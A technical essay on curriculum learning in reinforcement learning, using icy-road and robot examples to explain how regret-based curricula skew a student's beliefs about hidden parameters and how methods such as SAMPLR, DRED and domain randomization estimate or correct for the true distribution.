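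Memory would matter most on heavily iced tracks, where a car could slow down after driving over several icy tiles. Cars trained by all four methods lacked memory, so its absence does not obviously favour SAMPLR. With memory, cars trained by naive grounding might recognize icy tracks and catch up with SAMPLR's cars, or SAMPLR's cars might benefit more because they had trained on more such tracks.

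The training settings were chosen using three of the 20 test circuits (Italy, Singapore and Germany) at an ice rate of 0.2, so that row of the results is not a completely fresh test. The settings shared by all the methods were tuned on domain randomization, which if anything favoured that baseline.

Two further controls would show which part of SAMPLR produced the gain:

- Fictitious transitions with a fixed, high share of icy tracks and no adaptive teacher. If these cars did as well as SAMPLR's, the extra ice would be enough and the regret score unnecessary.
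- Fictitious transitions on naively grounded levels. Drawing new ice at every step exposes the student to more varied outcomes, which might help even without a curriculum over ice.

### A test procedure

A designer can build on this experiment to test any of the corrections.

1. Measure the return on the true distribution, with visible features drawn as they will occur in use. The first row of the driving results combines realistic ice with unfamiliar circuits, so it also reflects how well the cars handle new bends. Choose the number of training runs in advance. With the variation seen here, a test that detects a true gap of 35 points between domain randomization and SAMPLR four times in five would need about 36 cars per method.
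2. Repeat the test at fixed hidden values, including zero and the values that are common in use. Half of all tracks under Beta(1, 15) have an ice rate below 4.5%, 90% are below 14% and 99% are below 26%. A sweep of 0, 0.05, 0.14, 0.26 and 0.4 would cover normal conditions as well as extreme ones. If the estimate of the true distribution changes later, the designer can reweight these scores instead of running the test again.
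3. Log the hidden values in the episodes that update the policy, both per track and per visited tile, and separately for each visible setting. For SAMPLR, keep one log for the main simulator and another for the fictitious one. The main simulator may show far too much ice, but the ice in the fictitious one should match the posterior. After 20 dry tiles, for example, it should put ice on the next tile 2.8% of the time.
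4. Train a control with naive grounding for the same number of steps and, if the correction is slower, another for the same computing time.
5. Compare the corrected student with the control level by level. This shows whether better driving on ice came at the expense of dry roads, which an average can hide.
6. Estimate the odds of the hazard that the student's behaviour implies.

If the hazard is either present or absent, the tester can do step 6 by giving the student evidence in measured amounts. With the thermometer from the earlier example, each independent warm reading divides the odds of ice by four, and driving fast is best once the odds fall below 1 to 11. Suppose a car still drives slowly after one warm reading but drives fast after two. Its starting odds were between 4 to 11 and 16 to 11, so it acts as if the ice rate were between 27% and 59%. A car with the correct odds for a 5%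 ice rate would drive fast without any reading. The tester can't estimate the starting odds by changing the penalty for skidding during the test, because the car learned the old penalty in training and can't observe the new one.

The racing car has no thermometer and chooses from a continuous range of speeds, so the tester needs reference cars trained at known ice rates. Suppose cars trained at 2%, 6% and 12% ice enter the same bend at 60, 55 and 45 km/h, before meeting any ice. A car that enters at 58 km/h then has an implied ice rate of about 3.6%. The reference cars need the same network and reward as the car under test, and similar skill on ice, because a car that recovers well from skids can safely drive faster.

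The table compares a corrected car with a reference car trained at the true ice rate. Together with a test that starts just after a skid, this comparison distinguishes a car that misjudges how likely ice is from one that lacks practice with skids.

| Speed before any ice | Recovery after a skid | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Similar or better | The car's implied ice rate is too high |
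| Higher | Similar | The car's implied ice rate is too low |
| Similar | Worse | Too little practice on ice |
| Similar | Better | The correction kept the odds right and added practice |

### How recent benchmarks compare

The October 2026 benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues covers part of this procedure. They ran 14 curricula on five simulated four-legged robots, with five runs for each combination. The curriculum controls the terrain, which is hidden from the robot while it stands on the flat disc where each level begins.

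On three of the robots, the simulator also varies hidden physics. For the W01-TEK robot, it randomizes friction, body and leg masses, and motor strength and damping. It draws new values each time it resets the robots onto their levels, whatever terrain the curriculum has chosen, so these curricula cannot skew the odds of a slippery surface. This amounts to naive grounding for physics if the random ranges match the real ones. However, the final evaluation turns the variation off, so the benchmark has no scores at different friction levels.

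It does include a sweep over terrain. The testers increase one feature at a time, such as stair height, while keeping the others flat, and record the largest value at which the robot still succeeds half the time. The best method on the Go1 robot reached 4.1 cm on upward stairs. Running the same sweep over friction would cover step 2 for hidden physics.

Gilewicz and colleagues also provide a good model for the level-by-level comparison in step 5. They pool 40 episodes per level for each method, then compare the differences with those that chance alone would produce between two identical policies. Like Rutherford and colleagues, they also score the worst levels on fresh episodes. If 2,000 levels all had a true success rate of 50%, and the worst quarter were chosen using four episodes per level and scored on those same episodes, their measured success rate would be only 19%.

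One of their results shows why domain randomization should not be the only baseline. On the hardest random terrain, domain randomization trained on exactly the distribution used in the test, yet it was significantly worse than the best method on every robot. On two of the robots, the best method was a curriculum that makes each terrain harder as the robot succeeds and easier as it fails. It solved 43.5% of these levels on W01-TEK and 19.1% on Go1. Training with the right odds does not help much if the student fails to learn the task. A curriculum can therefore beat domain randomization on the true distribution while still teaching the wrong odds, because the extra skill outweighs the loss from those odds. Detecting that loss requires a control with naive grounding.

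Other results from the benchmark are harder to interpret. On Barkour, robots trained only on easy terrain solved 59.5% of moderately easy levels, while robots trained on the full range solved 20.9%. Training on easy terrain may have helped the first group learn to walk. But a robot that cannot see the ground and has trained only on easy terrain will also step as if the ground ahead were easy, which suits moderately easy levels. Measuring how each robot steps on the flat disc, before it has felt any terrain, would help distinguish these explanations.

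Obando-Ceron and colleagues use a similar term, "curriculum-induced distribution shift", for the different problem of training levels that keep changing as the student learns. They study whether more stable optimization helps the student adapt to these changes. A student that adapts perfectly can still learn the curriculum's odds instead of the true ones, so stable training does not replace a test on the true distribution.

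SAMPLR is not among the 14 curricula in the robot benchmark, and no independent replication of the driving experiment appears to have been published. Computing time should be less of an obstacle than it was in 2022. The 40 final driving runs took about 1,140 hours in total, whereas most runs in the robot benchmark completed at least 300 million steps in less than one GPU-hour each.

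## Finding the true distribution when it is not known

Jiang and colleagues knew exactly how common ice was in their driving test because they chose the distribution themselves. A designer who trains a car for real roads has to find the true distribution P̄, because every correction requires it. How the designer can find it depends on what information they have.

| What the designer has | Example | How to get P̄ |
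|---|---|---|
| A specification | Dice or shuffled cards | Calculate it from the rules |
| Field records | Logs of past road conditions | Fit a distribution to them |
| A few sample levels | Several hundred building plans | Train a model that generates similar levels |
| Nothing reliable | A region with no records | Assume a prior, or use a rule that needs none |

Jiang and colleagues give games of chance as an example of tasks whose rules determine the distribution. If a player has seen 10 cards from a shuffled deck of 52, each of the other 42 is equally likely to come next, so the distribution is known without data. Outside games, few hidden parameters have a distribution set by rules.

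### Estimating frequencies from field records

With records of past drives, the designer can estimate how often roads are icy. Suppose the true rate is 5%, and the car should drive slowly if the rate is above 8.3%, as in the earlier example. With 24 independent records, the estimate has a 12% chance of landing above 8.3% and leading to the wrong speed. The chance falls to 6% with 100 records and about 0.2% with 400. But real drives are seldom independent. A cold week freezes many roads at once, so 400 drives from a single winter may be a poor guide to the next.

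The average rate is not enough if the car can learn about a road as it drives. In Jiang and colleagues' driving task, for example, a designer who gave every track the average ice rate of 6.25% would train a car that learned nothing from meeting 5 icy tiles in 20. To fit a Beta(α, β) distribution, the designer needs the mean m and the variance v of the ice rate across drives:

α + β = m(1 − m)/v − 1

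A mean of 6.25% and a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points imply that the two beta parameters sum to about 16, which gives Beta(1, 15). The drives have to be long, because on short drives chance makes the measured rates vary more than the true rates do.

Roboticists have a more general technique, offline domain randomization, which fits a distribution over simulator settings to data from the real system. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, describe it as choosing the distribution p that maximizes

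Σ log E_{ξ∼p}[P_ξ(s′ | s, a)]

The sum runs over recorded transitions from state s to state s′ under action a, and ξ stands for physical parameters such as friction. They proved that, as the data grow, the fitted distribution converges to a single point at the true parameters, provided that all the data come from one system with a fixed ξ and that no other mixture of settings explains them equally well.

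This suits a designer who has one robot and doesn't know its friction. It does not tell the designer how often a hidden value occurs across many roads. Because the formula averages over ξ separately for each transition, it can even miss the variation between roads. The chance that a single tile is icy depends only on the average ice rate, so Beta(1, 15) and a constant 6.25% fit the records equally well. To tell them apart, the designer has to keep the tiles from each drive together and average over ice rates once per drive:

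Σ_drives log E_{q∼p}[Π_tiles P_q(tile)]

Here q is the ice rate of one drive and P_q(tile) is the probability of what the car found on that tile.

More data will not help if the records are biased. Jiang and colleagues warn that if SAMPLR uses a biased estimate of user demographics, the resulting policy may still favour some groups. When the system cannot identify a user's group, it will favour the groups over-represented in the records. Road records can also make ice look rarer than it is, because people drive less when the forecast is bad and a car may detect ice only when it brakes. None of the corrections can reveal this bias, because each uses the estimate as if it were the true distribution.

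### Updating the estimate during training

If samples from P̄ are hard to collect, the designer may have only a few when training starts. Jiang and colleagues suggest learning an estimate of P̄ from the samples as they arrive and using it in SAMPLR's belief model. They did not test this, but the icy road example shows how it could work.

1. Start with a prior, such as one that treats every ice rate as equally likely.
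2. After n real drives, k of them icy, set the estimate to (k + 1)/(n + 2).
3. Use the current estimate to draw the ice in fictitious transitions.
4. Repeat as new records arrive.

With no ice in the records, the estimate falls below 8.3% after 11 drives. If one drive was icy, this takes 23 drives. Until then the student learns to drive slowly, and it then needs enough training to unlearn the habit. The scores in the replay buffer are also based on earlier estimates. The designer should therefore fix the estimate well before training ends.

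The records must come from the real world or from a generator that the designer knows to be accurate. The curriculum's logs are unsuitable because their mix of levels depends on the student's learning history, as Obando-Ceron and colleagues note.

### How far an estimate can err

For a single choice of speed, the loss from a wrong estimate of the ice rate is easy to bound. At an ice rate of p, driving fast returns 4 − 48p more than driving slowly, so the two speeds are equally good at about 8.3%. If the estimate is off by d, the agent loses at most 48d per drive, and it loses nothing if the estimate and the true rate are on the same side of 8.3%. For an error of five percentage points, the loss is at most 2.4 per drive.

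The margin for error also depends on the evidence the car has before it chooses. The table assumes a true ice rate of 5% and the thermometer from the earlier example, which is right 80% of the time.

| Evidence | Estimates that lead to the best policy | Loss if the estimate is 1% | Loss if the estimate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 8.3% | 0 | 1.6 |
| One reading | 2.2% to 26.7% | 1.0 | 0 |
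| Two independent readings | 0.6% to 8.3% | 0 | 0.5 |

More evidence does not always widen the margin. When two thermometer readings conflict, as they do on 32% of drives, the car has only its prior to go on. An estimate of 10% therefore still causes a loss, although a smaller one than with no thermometer.

In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) proved a general bound on how much a wrong prior can change an agent's expected reward under Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis from its posterior and acts as if it were true. The change is at most about H²ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps and ε is the total variation distance between the wrong prior and the correct one. This distance is the largest difference in the probability the two priors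 give to any event. If they put the chance of ice at 5% and 8%, ε is 0.03.

The bound holds for partially observable problems and any form of prior. It also shows that small errors in the prior have limited effects. But in a 100-step episode H² is 10,000, so the bound is too loose to be useful unless the two priors are almost identical. A designer will usually learn more by training students on a low, a middle and a high estimate and testing each student at all three rates.

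### Generating levels from a few samples

Sometimes the designer has examples of whole levels but cannot write down the rule that produced them. For this case, *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) presents data-regularised environment design, a method that learns to generate levels resembling the examples. The method uses a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a level into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into a level.

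1. Train the autoencoder on the sample levels, and put those levels in a replay buffer.
2. Draw levels from the buffer, train the student on them and update their scores. The score is the average gap, in either direction, between the return that the student predicted and the return it got.
3. Pick random pairs of sample levels, blend their compressed codes and decode the results into new levels.
4. Let the student play the new levels without learning from them. Add a level to the buffer if the student solved it at least once and its score beats that of the lowest-scoring generated level there.
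5. Repeat from step 2, starting with replay of the original samples only and gradually shifting score-based replay to the whole buffer.

Step 5 protects the student early in training, which is when Garcin and colleagues found that unrepresentative levels did the most harm. Even at the end of training, 30% of replayed levels are chosen by how long ago the student last saw them, and these come only from the original samples.

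Prioritizing by value loss in step 2 is meant to prevent memorization. The network has to recognize a particular level to predict its return exactly, so a very low loss can be a sign of memorization. In 16 video games with 200 training levels each, Garcin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the level from the network's internal state. The classifier succeeded 49% of the time when the network had trained on levels drawn uniformly, and 35% when training had favoured levels with high value loss.

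#### The moss and lava test

In the main experiment, the student has to find a goal in a grid world that it cannot see at the start. It sees only a few tiles around it. As in the earlier cave example, green moss tends to grow near the goal and orange lava far from it, so the best strategy is to search where there is more moss and less lava. Stepping on lava ends the episode without reward.

The goal's position is a hidden parameter, and the tiles are evidence about it. If a generator scatters moss and lava at random, the student learns that these tiles are unrelated to the goal's position. This differs from changing the ice rate because the generator alters how the tiles relate to the hidden parameter as well as how often each hidden value occurs.

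Garcin and colleagues gave their method 512 sample levels and measured shift in two ways. The first measure, ShiftGap, is the student's average return on levels as the curriculum samples them, minus its average return on the original samples weighted equally. A large positive gap means the student has become good at the curriculum's levels but not at the target ones. The second measure compares how often each type of tile appears at each distance from the goal in training and in the samples, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match.

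The table gives mean scores over five training runs. The held-out levels come from the same distribution as the samples. The edge cases have much less moss, and half of them also have more lava. The large levels have nine times the area.

| Method | Held-out levels | Edge cases | Large levels | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRED | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Prioritized Level Replay on the samples | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
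| Uniform sampling of the samples | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| ACCEL | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| PLR⊥ | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

DRED's score was 1.2 times the next best on held-out levels, twice the next best on edge cases and three times the next best on large levels. Avoiding shift does not explain all of this advantage, because uniform sampling also has no shift. Students trained with uniform sampling scored 0.93 on the 512 training levels but only 0.67 on held-out levels, so they had partly memorized the training levels. DRED did better than uniform sampling because it had more levels, and it outperformed the last three methods largely because it had the right kind of levels.

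Those three methods also never saw the samples, which makes the comparison uneven. A fairer baseline is a version of ACCEL that started with the 512 samples in its buffer. It scored 0.49 on held-out levels, because its random edits soon produced levels unlike the samples. Adding DRED's gradual schedule to that version raised the score to 0.77, and replacing the random edits with the autoencoder raised it to 0.82. Most of the improvement on held-out levels therefore came from how often the student trained on real samples, especially early on, rather than from the generative model.

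Prioritized Level Replay shows again that a measurable shift need not be harmful. It used only the original samples but changed how often each one appeared, which produced a divergence of 0.29, and it still scored slightly higher than uniform sampling.

#### What the samples leave out

Garcin and colleagues contrast their method, DRED, with SAMPLR, which needs direct access to the true distribution. DRED does not fully replace SAMPLR, because it does not correct the student's odds. It trains the student on real outcomes from a curriculum that samples levels with high value loss more often, and that loss can stay high wherever a hidden parameter makes the return unpredictable. A designer could combine the two methods by using DRED's generative model as an estimate of P̄, then redrawing hidden features from it for each visible layout.

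Samples can also miss rare hazards. If a hazard occurs in one level in a thousand, there is a 60% chance that 512 sampled levels don't contain it. Blending the codes of existing levels is then unlikely to produce it, so the designer has to add the hazard by hand and estimate its frequency from another source.

### Real tasks in robot curricula

In *Grounded Curriculum Learning*, a robotics paper, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) put real tasks directly into a regret-based curriculum. They also train an autoencoder on sample tasks. The teacher is a learning agent that chooses a compressed code, which the decoder turns into a task. It chooses based on the previous task and how well the student did, and its reward is the same regret estimate as in PAIRED. At each step, the algorithm takes a task from the real set with probability ε and otherwise uses the teacher's.

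The experiment used a simulated wheeled robot that had to cross a cluttered area without touching anything. A standard map generator stood in for the real world, supplying the "real" tasks for training and other maps for the test. The method's success rate was 81.85%, compared with 76.67% for CLUTR, an earlier automatic curriculum, and 76.83% for a curriculum designed by hand. The paper reports improvements of 6.8% and 6.5%, which are relative; the absolute gains are about five percentage points.

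Each result averages three runs. If the reported standard deviations describe variation between runs, a Welch t-test gives p-values of about 0.07 against CLUTR and 0.2 against the hand-designed curriculum, so the advantage is plausible but not firmly established. Without real tasks in the curriculum, the success rate was 76.36%, about the same as CLUTR's.

*GACL* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same design and reports the same navigation figures, so its 6.8% improvement is not an independent replication. The new result is for a simulated four-legged robot in confined spaces with rough ground and low ceilings. The robot succeeded 79.21% of the time with GACL, compared with 74.65% with CLUTR, a relative gain of 6.1%. Removing the real tasks lowered success by 5.1 percentage points. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that pre-training needs enough real task data, and suggest adapting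 ε during training instead of keeping it fixed.

Mixing in real tasks reduces a shift but doesn't remove it. Suppose 5% of real roads are icy and a teacher puts ice on half of the roads it generates. If the student trains on equal numbers of each, 27.5% of its roads are icy and it drives slowly. To keep the overall rate below 8.3%, at least 93% of the roads would have to be real, which would leave the teacher with little influence.

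This matters less for the robots, because the curriculum controls obstacles and terrain that they can largely sense. The methods based on data or samples differ in which features they match to the target:

| Method | Features matched to data or samples | Visible to the student? | Effect on the odds of hidden parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline domain randomization | Physical parameters such as friction | No | Fits one fixed value, not how often each value occurs |
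| DRED | Whole layouts, including clues and goal | Clues when nearby, but not a distant goal | Roughly preserves the link between clues and goal, but replay can still skew it |
| Grounded Curriculum Learning and GACL | Obstacle maps and terrain | Mostly | None for parameters outside the maps, such as a slippery floor |

### When nobody knows the odds

If there are no useful records or samples, researchers disagree about whether the designer should assume a prior at all.

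Minimax regret needs no prior. Its advocates can argue that an invented prior gives false precision, and that a bad guess can lead to low returns. A designer who wrongly assumed 2% ice would train a car that always drives fast, and at a true rate of 30% that car would return −5 per drive. At the same rate, the minimax regret policy for the icy road, which drives fast one time in twelve, would return 4.5. Whatever the true rate, its average return is at most 3.7 below that of a driver who could see the ice.

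A prior can be spread evenly in more than one way, and the choice can change how fast the car should drive. Suppose the designer believes only that the rate lies between 0.1% and 30%. If all rates in that range are equally likely, the average is 15% and the car should drive slowly. If the designer instead spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% gets as much as the range from 1% to 10%, the average is 5.2% and the car should drive fast.

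A Bayesian can reply that minimax regret also relies on assumptions. On the icy road, its policy would be optimal at an ice rate of 8.3%, a figure that depends on the rewards and not on the weather. The table compares this policy with one based on a uniform prior from 0% to 100%, which always drives slowly.

| True ice rate | Best return for a car that knows the rate | Minimax regret | Uniform prior |
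|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 7.5 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 5.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 0.3 | 4.0 |

In this example, minimax regret gains at most 0.3 when ice is rare and loses up to 3.7 when it is common. A Bayesian policy also uses new evidence consistently, whereas reapplying minimax regret after each observation can discard that evidence, as in the betting example.

#### Keeping a belief about the place of use

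With the Bayesian approach, the agent can revise its guess about the true distribution as it learns more. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) gives the agent a belief about which domain it is in, meaning which version of the environment's probabilities applies. The paper's example is a delivery rover built for a temperate city and then used somewhere with different friction and visibility. A causal model breaks the environment into separate mechanisms, and a shift σ changes one or more of them.

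The agent tracks the state s and the shift σ together. After action a and observation o′, its new belief is

b′(s′, σ) ∝ O(s′, o′) · Σ_s b(s, σ) · T(s′ | s, a; σ)

O is 1 if the observation fits the new state and 0 otherwise, and T is the transition probability under that shift. If the designer knows nothing about the states or the shifts, Ceriscioli and Mohan suggest uniform priors over both.

Suppose a car may be in a mild region, where 2% of roads are icy, or a cold one, where 30% are. If both are equally likely at first, the expected rate is 16% and the car drives slowly. Each dry road multiplies the odds of the cold region by 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71. After four dry roads the expected rate is 7.8%, and the car can drive fast. An icy road multiplies the odds of the cold region by 15. The car needs a memory that lasts from one drive to the next, because if its memory were cleared after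 each episode, its estimate would return to 16% every time.

Ceriscioli and Mohan proved that the best achievable return remains a piecewise linear and convex function of the agent's belief when the shift is unknown, so standard planning algorithms for partially observable problems still apply. For a fixed plan, expected return changes linearly with the belief. The best achievable return at each belief is the highest of these lines, which gives the function its shape. On the icy road, the lines are the average returns of the two speeds, and they cross at the flipping point.

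The paper is purely theoretical. Its method works only if the true domain is among those the designer has listed. The prior still matters until enough evidence arrives, so later updates don't help a car that has to choose correctly on its first drive.

#### Using the frequencies that are known

A compromise is to use known frequencies where they exist and minimax regret for everything else. SAMPLR takes this approach, using P̄ for the hidden parameters and a regret-based teacher to choose levels. A student that can see a winding road doesn't need to know how common such roads are, but it needs practice on them. Jiang and colleagues' theorem on robust Bayes optimality supports this combination, subject to the gaps in its proof discussed earlier.

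The same idea can work when the designer knows a frequency only roughly. Suppose the records show that the ice rate is between 2% and 15%. The designer can measure each policy's loss relative to a car that knows the rate but cannot see the ice, and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over that range. Always driving slowly could lose up to 3.0 per drive, and always driving fast up to 3.2. Driving fast 49% of the time loses at most 1.6. The ordinary minimax regret policy, which does not use the records, could lose up to 2.8.

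A Bayesian would object that the limits of 2% and 15% are also a judgement, and that the policy treats both ends of the range as equally serious even if the records make 15% very unlikely. A supporter of minimax regret would answer that a range is easier to defend than a full distribution. Which objection matters more depends partly on how the designer will use the car. If it belongs to a large fleet that reports road conditions, a somewhat wrong prior does little lasting harm, because the designer can soon replace it with data. If the car gets no feedback and one bad winter would be unacceptable, the case for protecting against the whole range is stronger.
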